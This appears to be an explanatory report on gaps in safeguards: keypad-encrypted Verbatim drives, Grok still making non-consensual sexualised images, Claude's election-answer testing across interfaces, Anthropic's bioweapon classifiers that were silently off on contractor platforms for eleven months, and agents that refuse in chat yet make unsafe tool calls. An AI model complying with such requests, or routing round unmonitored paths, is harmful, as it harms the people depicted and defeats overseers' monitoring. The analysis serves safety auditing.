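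Seagate, whose drives were not in the study, replied that it was unaffected. It said its drives had "certified mitigations" for a list of threats, the first being the lack of a link between password and key, and that independent laboratories had validated them. This is still the company's own summary of the laboratories' work, but it is more useful than a certificate number alone because a buyer can check whether the evaluations covered each threat.

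Microsoft took longer to change BitLocker's default. In 2018 it told administrators about a setting that forced software encryption, and warned that changing it would not affect data the drive had already encrypted. A preview version of Windows then stopped delegating encryption to the drive, and an update on 24 September 2019 brought the change to existing Windows 10 systems. According to the release note quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Windows BitLocker no longer trusts SSD hardware protection*, the update made software encryption the default for newly encrypted drives. For existing drives, "the type of encryption will not change", so someone who had turned on BitLocker in 2017 could install every update and still be relying on a flawed drive.

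Such users had to re-encrypt their disks. The CERT Coordination Center advised them to change the setting, then turn BitLocker off and on again. Microsoft instead called for a complete new installation with the disk reformatted.

Meijer and van Gastel recommended simpler standards with a public reference implementation, published designs, and compliance tests that also examine the cryptography. They advised owners to add encryption software, preferably open-source and audited. Owners could leave the drive's own encryption on, because the two can run together and the drive encrypts everything in any case.

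### Verbatim's keypad drives

Verbatim, one of the three companies with faulty sticks in 2010, later sold USB drives with a keypad on the case. The owner types a passcode into the drive itself, so the computer doesn't need a login program to verify the user. *SYSS-2025-015* (Deeg, 2025) quotes the company's description of one of these drives, the Keypad Secure. According to that description, the drive encrypts all data with 256-bit AES in hardware, and it locks and needs reformatting after 20 failed passcode attempts.

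The 20-attempt limit is essential because the passcode is so short. It has between 5 and 12 digits, so the number of possible passcodes is:

10⁵ + 10⁶ + … + 10¹² = 1,111,111,100,000 ≈ 2⁴⁰

Nobody could try every 256-bit AES key, but a computer can work through 2⁴⁰ passcodes, so a thief who can keep guessing will eventually find the right one. If a working limit stops the thief after 20 random guesses, the chance of finding a random 8-digit passcode is 1 in 5 million.

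In 2022 Matthias Deeg, a researcher at SySS, found that the limit on passcode attempts could not protect the Keypad Secure. The drive's design let an attacker collect everything needed to test passcodes on another computer, where no limit applied. SySS also criticised the drive's encryption, which used AES in its crudest mode, ECB, and so left repeating patterns visible. SySS published the findings on 8 June, after reporting them to Verbatim more than once (SySS, 2022).

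Verbatim released firmware updates that year. *SYSS-2022-043* (Deeg, 2022), an advisory on the company's portable SSD, lists the solution status as "Fixed", dated July 2022.

Deeg then tested the updated products and found them still vulnerable. Verbatim had replaced ECB with XTS, which hides such patterns, and had changed how the Keypad Secure checked the passcode. But an attacker could still collect everything needed to guess the passcode offline, and heise online's *Verbatim's encrypting USB drives remain insecure* reports that a demonstration on current firmware took less than nine seconds. XTS improved the encryption but didn't stop a thief who could find the passcode, because the right passcode decrypts the data in either mode.

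According to heise online, the problem affects three models (a USB stick, a portable SSD and a portable hard drive), and the promised lock after 20 failed attempts does not work. The devices also cannot check whether their firmware is genuine, so Deeg could load altered versions. Verbatim had encrypted the firmware only with XOR and two fixed keys, much as the 2008 drives had scrambled their data.

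A short passcode can be safe if every guess has to go through a chip that holds its own secret and limits attempts. The identifier in a Mac's chip serves a similar purpose for FileVault, so copying the disk isn't enough to start guessing. Verbatim's drives would need something equivalent, which new firmware probably can't supply. heise online also questions whether Verbatim can secure the basic hardware design.

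Deeg reported his new findings to Verbatim in February 2025 and again in March. When SySS published them on 20 October, it listed the Keypad Secure's flaw as open, with no known solution. By then Deeg had found three versions of the hardware with different controller chips. He would have to adapt his attacks for the newest version, but its encrypted data contained repeating patterns, the weakness that the 2022 update had removed from the older drives.

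## One AI product with several interfaces: Grok's image limits and Claude's voting answers

A thief needed the hardware and some technical skill to get past the drives' protection, but a user may be able to get a different answer from an AI model just by opening a different app. This is because companies often offer one model through several interfaces and protect each separately. In January 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, limited the images its chatbot Grok would make through one interface, but users could still make them through others. That autumn Anthropic and a nonprofit disagreed about a test of Claude's answers on how to vote, because part of the test had used the developer interface and some of Claude's safeguards run only in the app.

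### Grok's limits in January 2026

People can use Grok inside X, Musk's social network, or through a separate app and website. On X they can also mention Grok in a public post, and its account replies publicly. In the summer of 2025, xAI added an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content, according to Desmarais's Euronews report, *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*. Around the end of the year, users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, mostly women but also some children.

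*Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites an analysis of one 24-hour period in late December, when Grok's image generator was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour at its peak. Grok typically refused to make nude images at the time, but it agreed to put the people in photographs into revealing clothes. By 6 January, xAI faced a backlash from governments around the world, as Chan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*.

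The first new limit came on Friday 9 January, when Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images, a feature X had at first offered free with daily limits. The standalone Grok app still made pictures for people without a subscription, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Grok's website and an edit button on X also still worked without a subscription.

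A paywall checks the user's account, regardless of what the user requests. It reduces the number of people who can make such images, and it may discourage some of the rest because the company has their payment details. But subscribers could still request the same pictures, and because the limit covered only one path, anyone else could switch to the app.

On 14 January X announced that it had "implemented technological measures" to stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Accounts of how far this went differ. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes a worldwide block on such edits, and a block on newly generated images of this kind where they are illegal. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times* describes a block on sexualised images in public posts on X, with further restrictions in unspecified jurisdictions "where such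 content is illegal". Both could be accurate, because a block can apply in every country without covering every interface.

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, soon found that Grok could still make sexualised images of individuals. Desmarais reports that the restrictions on X did not stop people who used Grok's own website or Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. That share doesn't show whether the new rule was failing, since xAI openly offered adult content and many of the images may have shown invented people.

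When Euronews asked Grok for a sexual image on 20 January, however, it received a refusal and a reply that xAI had blocked pictures of real people in revealing clothes. One refusal can't show that a block works everywhere. Grok's explanation is also poor evidence, because a language model can describe a safeguard from news reports or its instructions even if no filter is running.

### Reuters' test of Grok

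Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the US and the UK, ran a more systematic test, which the agency published on 3 February. They gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked it to show the person in a sexually provocative or humiliating pose. They told it that the person was a friend, a colleague or a stranger who had not consented. They didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok didn't produce any.

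| Dates | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful cases in the first batch, the reporters also warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they told it that they would use the picture to degrade the person. These warnings make the result hard to excuse, because they left no reason to assume that the person had agreed.

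The first batch began on the day of X's announcement, so some of the early prompts may have reached Grok before the new limits took effect. The second batch came almost two weeks later, and Grok still complied with two requests in three. Reuters couldn't determine whether the lower rate reflected a change to the model, a change of policy or chance, and neither X nor xAI answered its questions about this. The numbers don't rule out chance, because a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in ten even if Grok's true rate had stayed the same.

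The failed requests may not all have been refusals. Grok produced no sexualised image of the person for 24 of the 98 prompts, but it described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases. In the others, it gave no reply, returned a generic error message, or made pictures of somebody else, apparently an invented person. A tester without access to the system's internals can't easily tell whether a filter or a fault caused these results.

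The reporters put the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Alphabet's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined every time, usually with a warning about non-consensual content. xAI's competitors could already refuse these requests, so the limits of the technology don't explain Grok's results. Meta told Reuters that its tools would not comply with requests for non-consensual intimate images, and OpenAI said that it had safeguards in place. xAI repeatedly sent the stock reply "Legacy Media Lies", which Euronews also received in an automated message.

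Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing sexualised images in the same large numbers, although the chatbot still made them on request. xAI had probably restricted the public account and left the model much as it was, because training the model to refuse would probably have led to refusals wherever that model ran. This is an inference from Grok's output, and xAI might instead have been running different versions of the model on different interfaces.

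Restricting the public account made it harder to harass a woman by having Grok reply to her own photograph with an altered version, which she and her followers could see at once. But someone could still make the same picture in a private chat and post it by hand.

### The regulators' response

Officials generally applauded the January announcement. The British media regulator, Ofcom, called it "a welcome development", and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. The European Commission was more cautious. It promised to assess the changes carefully, and on 26 January it announced an investigation into X. Its caution looks wiser in hindsight, because the announcement mainly concerned what the public could see on X, and an official who checked only there would have found a real improvement.

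When Reuters published its test in February, Ofcom was still investigating X "as a matter of the highest priority". In the US, 35 state attorneys general had written to ask xAI how it would prevent Grok from producing non-consensual images of people in revealing clothes or suggestive poses. They asked about Grok as a whole, so xAI could not fully answer them by describing its limits on X. California's attorney general had sent a letter on 16 January ordering X and Grok to stop generating explicit images of people without their consent, and the office's own investigation was "still very much underway".

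James Broomhall, a lawyer at the British firm Grosvenor Law, told Reuters that a company like xAI could face "significant fines" under Britain's Online Safety Act if someone could show that it had not properly policed its tools. Wayne Unger, a law professor at Quinnipiac University, also told Reuters that the US Federal Trade Commission could act against unfair or deceptive practices, but that state action was more likely.

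### The test of voting answers

The other dispute concerns mistakes, not abuse. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to put common voter questions to seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. Gardner (2026) gives interim results from 151,872 answers about 63 close races in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The researchers took their questions verbatim from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions.

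In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. A smaller share, 5.9%, could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. About a third of Claude's answers on how to vote were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

NPR reported the companies' replies in November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the web interface.

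Anthropic's objection is reasonable. Gardner names the products in the October release but doesn't say which interface the researchers used for each. If they reached Claude partly through the developer interface and some of its competitors through their public websites, the ranking compares interfaces as well as products. A reader who wants to know what answers voters get in the Claude app needs results from the app.

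### Which of Claude's safeguards are in the app

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes most of the protections involved. The table sorts them by where they operate.

| Safeguard | Where it operates | On the developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Training to treat political views even-handedly | In the model's weights | Present |
| Classifiers that look for election abuse | On the company's servers | Usually present |
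| System prompt with instructions on political neutrality | Claude.ai, the consumer product | Absent unless the developer writes something similar |
| Web search for recent information | Claude.ai, when enabled | Present only if the developer turns it on |
| Banner that points voters to an official source | The Claude.ai display | Absent |

The protections in the first two rows are the most likely to reach every user, but they deal with bias and abuse rather than errors such as a wrong registration deadline. For dates and polling places, Claude depends mostly on search and the banner, and a developer's product may have neither. Anthropic could therefore be right that its safeguards were missing from part of the test, even though the model was the same.

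Anthropic's published test scores don't settle the question either. In April it gave two of its models 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, and they responded appropriately 100% and 99.8% of the time. That is an excellent result on misuse, but a model that refuses every request for election misinformation can still give a voter last year's deadline.

The banner is the clearest example of a safeguard that exists only in the app. When someone on Claude.ai asks about registration, polling places or election dates, the app displays a link to TurboVote, a service run by the nonpartisan nonprofit Democracy Works. Tech Policy Press notes that the banner appears in addition to Claude's usual answer, so it doesn't correct that answer. If the researchers scored only the text of each reply, the missing banner can't explain the error rate, because a wrong date would count as an error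 with or without it. The banner might still have helped a real voter who followed the link, so a fair test would record it separately.

Search could matter much more. Claude learned from a fixed set of data, so without search it doesn't automatically know about recent changes. In April, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on more than 600 questions about the midterms, and they searched 92% and 95% of the time, respectively. Even if every answer without a search had been wrong, missing searches would explain at most 8 errors per 100 answers, far fewer than the one in three that the nonprofit reported. Newer models and different questions might give other figures, but either search was off for many of the nonprofit's questions, or Claude often searched and still answered incorrectly.

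Another finding from the same project suggests that search was on at least some of the time. On 20 October, Wedgewood Polls, a polling firm that had first appeared in June, admitted to inventing its data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that 869 of the AI answers collected since 24 July quoted one of its polls, and 147 of those came from Claude. Most of the 869 answers cited websites that collect polls. Claude could hardly have quoted such recent polls without access to the web. Those answers were about who was ahead, not how to vote, so they don't prove that search was on for the voting questions. They show that search can bring in false information along with current information.

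The date of the test matters too, because Anthropic was changing the app during the campaign. In mid-October it announced that Claude would draw on Democracy Works' database for voting information, as The News International reported in *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). The feature was due to start answering questions about polling places and identification later that month (EconoTimes, *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results*, 2026). The nonprofit published its interim test results on 26 October, so many of the answers in its October sample probably predate the feature. A voter who asked the same question in the app on 1 November may have received a better answer.

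OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes a similar plan, a partnership with Democracy Works to display voting information when people ask about it. A tester who reached OpenAI's model outside ChatGPT might well miss that information, just as a tester on Anthropic's developer interface would miss Claude's banner.

### The same objection in 2024

AI companies had raised similar objections before an earlier US election. In early 2024, the news organisation Proof News and its partners tested several models through their developer interfaces. The testers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these interfaces "don't always provide the same answers" as the chatbots' websites. Their experts rated half of the answers inaccurate. For example, Meta's Llama 2 answered that voters in California could vote by text message, and it invented a service for doing so.

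Quartz reported Meta's reply that the testers had "analyzed the wrong Meta product" because Llama 2 was a model for developers, not what the public would use to ask Meta about elections. The testers pointed out that people could use Llama 2 through other companies' chatbots, including Perplexity Labs and Poe. Meta was right about its own app, but its reply didn't help voters who had asked Llama 2 elsewhere.

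Timing also complicated that test. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* notes that it ran before Anthropic announced its first pop-up link to TurboVote in mid-February. The German research group AlgorithmWatch studied chatbots' answers about state elections and concluded that researchers need more than developer interfaces, which do not allow "fully realistic investigations". It asked companies to give researchers wider access.

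### Asking the same questions on both interfaces

Anthropic's objection and the nonprofit's reply could both be true. Some safeguards may have been off, and Claude may have done just as badly with them on. To find out, someone has to ask the same version of Claude the same questions on both interfaces at about the same time.

The questions have to match because some are much harder than others. Most sources agree on the date of a national election, but the rules for returning a postal ballot vary by state and sometimes change close to the election. If the researchers asked harder questions on one interface, the error rates could be similar even though the interfaces differ greatly, or they could differ only because of the questions.

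Matched questions also give more information than two averages. Suppose that a tester puts 100 questions to Claude on each interface and gets these invented results:

| | Right on the web | Wrong on the web |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the developer interface | 62 | 5 |
| Wrong on the developer interface | 25 | 8 |

Of 100 questions, Claude gets 33 wrong on the developer interface and 13 wrong on the web. It gets 62 right on both and 8 wrong on both, so the interfaces differ on only the other 30. The web version is right on 25 of those and the developer interface on 5. If the interface made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 3,000 tests. In this case Anthropic would be right that the developer interface gives a misleading picture of the app.

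Suppose Claude gets 33 questions wrong on the developer interface and 31 on the web, with 29 wrong on both. The app's extra safeguards would then barely improve accuracy, and the nonprofit would be right.

A language model can answer the same question differently on two tries, so the tester should ask each question several times on each interface. Otherwise some differences between the columns will be due to chance. The tester should also record whether Claude ran a search, and have someone score the answers without knowing which interface they came from.

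Anthropic has made a similar comparison for a different risk. In April it published results from tests of whether its models could run a political influence campaign from start to finish without human prompting. Its latest models refused nearly every task with training and safeguards in place, but two models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, completed more than half of the tasks when Anthropic deliberately removed the safeguards. Publishing results for voting questions from each interface would do much to settle the argument with the nonprofit.

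Even a clear success in the app would leave a problem in products built on Claude's developer interface. Many people did bring election questions to Claude.ai. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 0.51% of US conversations there were specifically about elections or voting in a week-long sample, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports more than 5% by Election Day. But both figures count only the consumer app. A local newspaper that builds a voter guide on the developer interface doesn't get the banner, and its readers may not know that Claude wrote the answers. The newspaper would have to connect the guide to an official source of voting information itself, and it would only know to do so if it knew that the app's safeguards don't come with the model.

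## Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers and the contractor platforms they missed

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. Earlier versions of these classifiers had held up well against thousands of hours of attacks. But for the first eleven months after Anthropic introduced the classifiers, they blocked nothing on the platforms where roughly 50,000 contractors worked with its models. Anthropic knew that some of Claude's election safeguards worked only in the app, but it did not know about this gap in a more important safeguard.

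### What the classifiers have to stop

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the stronger protections the company introduced that May. They are meant for models that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic applies them if it can't rule out that a model has this ability.

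Anthropic deliberately left less capable models out of its classifiers' coverage from the start, and these models have fewer protections. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) names Claude Sonnet 4 as a widely used model outside the stronger protections, because it knew noticeably less biology and chemistry than the company's best model. For such models, the company listed training against harmful answers and ways for people to report vulnerabilities.

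Anthropic expects that an amateur would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months to build a biological weapon. It is less worried about one leaked answer than about a universal jailbreak, a way of asking that gets accurate, detailed answers to most questions in a field. The classifiers can be useful without stopping every bad request, as long as they make a dependable jailbreak slow and difficult to find.

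### How well they resist attack

Anthropic tested earlier versions of the classifiers in a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. Even people who already had answers to seven questions needed at least three more hours for the last one.

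The participants also had a grader to tell them whether each answer was good enough, and they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback on the sixth question. A real attacker would have to judge the answers alone, and an amateur could easily accept a wrong one.

The grader gave points for details that an unguarded model often includes in its answers. Across the eight questions, successful jailbreaks averaged 4.8 points and the unguarded model averaged 7.0. Anthropic took this as evidence that many jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. That is probably true, but the participants moved on as soon as they had a passing score, which explains part of the difference. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the unguarded ones.

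In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that drew answers as detailed as an unguarded model's on most questions. The newer Constitutional Classifiers++ system did similarly well in 1,700 hours of attacks. Tests of the older versions don't show exactly how robust the classifiers Anthropic deployed in 2025 were, because those were smaller and had a lower target for false alarms. Anthropic acknowledged that they might be less robust.

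People still find ways past the classifiers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, the blogger thezvi notes that the UK AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. One of those sources is a bug bounty that paid up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or $520 an hour for someone who needed 50 hours. Anthropic also hired outside firms to watch public forums and black markets, and planned to fix many weaknesses within ten days by adjusting the classifiers.

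These measures do little on a route with no working classifier. Nobody needs a jailbreak there, so there is none for a bounty hunter to report or a criminal to sell.

### Users whom Anthropic exempted on purpose

Anthropic exempts some customers from the classifiers' restrictions when their work requires it. A vaccine laboratory, for instance, might ask so many questions about dangerous viruses that the classifiers would make the model useless to it. Anthropic manually checks that these organisations are legitimate, follow its policies and protect their information properly. The outside firms also look for leaked API keys, the codes that give software access to the models, especially those from exempted organisations.

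The classifiers block an exempted customer no more than they block someone who has found a gap. But Anthropic knows who the customer is, has a reason for the exemption, can withdraw it, and can include the customer when it estimates the total risk. In 2025 Anthropic considered whether an attacker might exploit an exemption and judged this unlikely. The company published that judgement, so outsiders can examine it even if they disagree.

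Anthropic has since turned this kind of difference into separate products. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two are versions of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in high-risk fields such as biology. A customer can tell from the product's name which level applies.

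### Eleven months on the contractor platforms

AI companies pay people to talk to their models and judge the answers, then use the results to train and test the models. Anthropic does this on what it calls human feedback platforms, with workers from outside vendors. Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its biological-weapons classifiers had not covered these platforms.

The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web, and affected around 133 million exchanges. It began as soon as Anthropic released the first models with the classifiers, so the classifiers had never covered the platforms, and there was no sudden drop in blocked requests for anyone to notice.

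The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, so they had much the same opportunity to ask for something dangerous as a customer using the chat app. The classifiers weren't running on the contractors' conversations. A worker who only picks the better of two prepared answers can't make such requests.

Vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic makes little of this in its own defence. It wrote that many of the vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". Anthropic uses "CB-1" for a model's abilities with known chemical and biological weapons, as opposed to novel ones. The threat actors it has in mind are individuals or small groups with limited resources, so the vendors' checks could have failed to stop fairly ordinary criminals.

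In a footnote, the company added that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. Red-teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses, so someone hired for that work could ask about weapons without looking suspicious. Getting the job would have been enough to use a model without the classifiers, whereas a vaccine laboratory first had to satisfy Anthropic's own reviewers.

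In a separate incident, also reported by The Next Web, some contractors did break the rules. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic found that a handful of people working for its data-labelling firms had obtained an API key through a security flaw. The key let them use models they didn't need for their work. One was Claude Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models, which ran without biological blocking and was available to them for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the workers got no model weights or customer data. thezvi thought it unlikely that they wanted help with weapons, and worried more that someone would use the answers to train a rival model.

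### One setting turned off the blocking and the flags

The fault was in a setting that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026), a technical summary of the affair, calls it a switch for internal testing. Such a switch has a legitimate use, but traffic from the contractor platforms carried the same "internal use" mark, so the system treated 50,000 outside workers like Anthropic's own testers.

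The mark turned off blocking, so the classifiers wouldn't stop a contractor's request about biological weapons or the model's answer. The model might still refuse because of its training.

Second, the mark turned off the recording of classifier flags, so flagged traffic on the contractor platforms "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Reviewers therefore received no flags from the platforms, just as they would have if no contractor had ever asked about weapons.

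The second effect probably explains why the gap lasted so long. Contractors on these platforms were attacking the models as part of their work, and a later search found hundreds of their conversations that looked dangerous. If the setting had turned off only the blocking, reviewers would have seen those conversations flagged but not blocked, and someone would probably have asked why. Anthropic could also have found the gap by comparing the number of exchanges on each platform with the number the classifiers logged.

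Turning off both together may have had a practical reason, since a tester who asks about weapons all day would fill the reviewers' queue with false alarms. But Anthropic could have kept the flags and labelled them as coming from tests, so that reviewers could set them aside and still notice an unexpected source. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) argues that an eleven-month gap in a critical control that "also silenced its own logging" is not a minor incident, whatever its consequences.

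The Next Web and rud.is report that the gap ended in April 2026, but neither explains how Anthropic discovered it or exactly what the company changed. The outside tip that month concerned the API key, so it doesn't show that an outsider also found this gap.

### The search of old conversations

The flags were gone, but Anthropic still had the conversation transcripts. It had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every human message from the affected period for harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The table sorts them using figures from The Next Web.

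| Who produced the transcripts | Marked as high risk | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | Not reported |
| Contractors in deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, apparently from this group |
| Other contractors | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read. They did identify a handful of potentially "dual-use" conversations, in which the information could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

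If many contractors had openly asked for help with a biological weapon, a search of every human message should have found some of them. The search result is therefore much more reassuring than the absence of complaints, and Anthropic could run the search only because it had kept the conversations. But the search has several weaknesses as a substitute for the missing classifiers.

Sonnet 5 searched only what the humans wrote, and might have found more if it had also searched the model's answers. Anthropic's newer classifiers check each answer together with the request.

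Sonnet 5 also seems to have flagged far fewer conversations than the classifiers would have. The Constitutional Classifiers++ system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, which would be about 66,500 flags in 133 million exchanges. That estimate isn't directly comparable with Sonnet 5's count, because a transcript can contain many exchanges, the contractors' work differed from ordinary use, and most of the 66,500 flags would probably have been false alarms. Still, a search that returns so few results must either be very accurate or use a strict definition of high risk, and a strict definition may leave out some harmful conversations.

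The red-teaming exercises could help show what share of dangerous biological requests Sonnet 5 missed. It marked 378 red-teaming transcripts. If 400 really contained such requests, it missed very few, and the 62 from other contractors are probably close to a full count. If 4,000 did, it missed more than nine in ten, and it might have missed a similar share of any real misuse. Anthropic presumably knows which exercises dealt with biology, so it could estimate this miss rate and publish it.

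The red-teaming transcripts deserved more attention than they received. Anthropic had admitted that a job as a red-teamer would have given an attacker what they needed, yet its staff read all the marked transcripts from other contractors and only 30 of the 378 from red-teamers. If ten of the 378 had been real attempts at misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. It would have missed a single attempt 92% of the time. Anthropic had just searched 133 million exchanges, so reading the other 348 transcripts would have been a modest job.

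Even then, someone reading the conversations might not be able to tell a red-teamer doing the job from one with other plans, because both would ask the same questions. Anthropic would also need to know whether each conversation matched the person's assigned work.

### How much harm the gap could have done

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. Besides the search, it notes that most of the conversations were short. It reasons that someone who wants to build a weapon needs sustained help over weeks, and that a few exchanges wouldn't help them much.

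Most conversations were short, but that is weak evidence here because one person could have had many of them on the same subject. Split evenly, 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people comes to 2,660 each, and Anthropic expects someone building a weapon to need only dozens of questions. The real distribution was surely uneven, and most contractors spent their time on assigned tasks. Anthropic could check for this by grouping the transcripts by contractor and looking at each person's questions together.

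thezvi also doubts that an attacker would need sustained help. Sustained use probably does raise the risk more, thezvi agrees, but an attacker might be stuck on just one or two steps, and a single conversation could be enough to solve them. This is a serious objection because a competent person who lacks one piece of knowledge may need much less help than a beginner.

Anthropic had conceded in 2025 that someone might get a useful plan from a model in a short time and then carry it out without further help, and that it couldn't be confident how likely this was. It set such cases aside in its main analysis because it thought that anyone who spent weeks or months on a weapon would benefit more from continuing advice. That is a reasonable way to decide which attacks the classifiers should resist first, but it is less useful for judging an incident in which contractors had unblocked access for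 eleven months and could have asked for either kind of help.

The better reason to think the gap did no harm is that very few people want to build such weapons, and those who do face many practical obstacles that a model can't remove. An attacker would also have had to discover that the contractor platforms lacked the classifiers, or find out by chance while working on one. A disaster was therefore unlikely, but Anthropic uses the classifiers because it doesn't want to rely on that.

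The same gap would be more dangerous with newer models. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not give well-resourced groups meaningful help with novel weapons. Anthropic judged that the later Claude Mythos 5 still fell short of the company's threshold for novel weapons, but found this much less clear than before. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

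### The risk rating that Anthropic had to correct

Anthropic published its February 2026 report while the gap was still open. The company said the report assessed its "activities as a whole" and covered all its models, including those used only internally. It listed the classifiers, the bug bounty and the manual vetting of exempted users among its protections, and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible".

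Yet the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", as Anthropic wrote in August. The company had made a point of including every model, and it took account of the relatively few customers it had vetted and exempted, but it overlooked tens of thousands of unvetted contractors who could also use the models.

In August Anthropic raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. thezvi found a "low, but not negligible" rating for biological weapons reasonable for now. But the correction shows that the original rating depended on an assumption about coverage that nobody had checked. Even perfect bug bounty results would not have made that assumption true.

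Anthropic also became less confident about the rest of its system. It wrote that finding this gap pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi thought this was the right worry, and was troubled that such mistakes often last so long and affect so much traffic. If someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, thezvi would now think there was a good chance that they had used an access path the classifiers didn't cover, rather than a jailbreak.

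That is a sensible conclusion to draw from one case. Anthropic had tested the classifiers' strength at length and paid outsiders to attack them, so a weakness there had a good chance of being found. No comparable group was looking for an internal route that lacked a classifier.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request an external review of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so for the August report. thezvi thought the Trust should at least request one next time. A reviewer with access to Anthropic's systems could check the figures, the search's miss rate and the other routes to the company's models.

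thezvi also praised Anthropic for revealing failures that it could have kept to itself. The company said that it did so partly to prompt other AI developers to check for the same gaps. The Next Web noted in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had been unusually careless or unusually open.

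## Tools, fine-tuning and downloaded weights

While the classifiers were off on Anthropic's contractor platforms, only a model's refusal training could stop a dangerous answer. People depend on that training elsewhere too. An AI agent can do harm through software commands that a filter built for written answers may not detect. A customer who fine-tunes a model can change what it refuses, sometimes without meaning to. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it with no filter at all. In each of these situations, refusals can be much weaker than in ordinary chat.

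### Refusing in words and refusing to act

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and blanks to fill in, such as the recipient and amount of a bank transfer. If the model writes a tool call, which is a request in the right format, the developer's software carries it out and returns the result to the model. Developers call a model set up this way an agent.

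A chat model can refuse a request by writing "I can't help with that", but an agent can write the same sentence and still carry out the request. Companies have mostly trained and tested refusals on written answers, so good results in chat don't show what an agent will do. In 2024, for example, Kumar and colleagues found that a browser agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks, although the model refused the same requests in chat.

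In the newest comparison, *Behavior Beyond Text* (October 2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. They put each harmful request to a model in plain chat, then with tools available, and then with tools and more insistent wording. A program checked every tool call against 20 fixed rules. Leaving out a required authorisation, for instance, broke a rule.

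Their main measure counts only the requests that a model had refused in chat:

divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call ÷ all requests refused in chat

A model that rarely refuses in chat therefore can't look better or worse for that reason alone. These are the results with tools and ordinary wording:

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe tool call |
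|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

In chat, Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests. Once it had tools, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289. False alarms can't explain much of this, because the rules flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless runs with tools.

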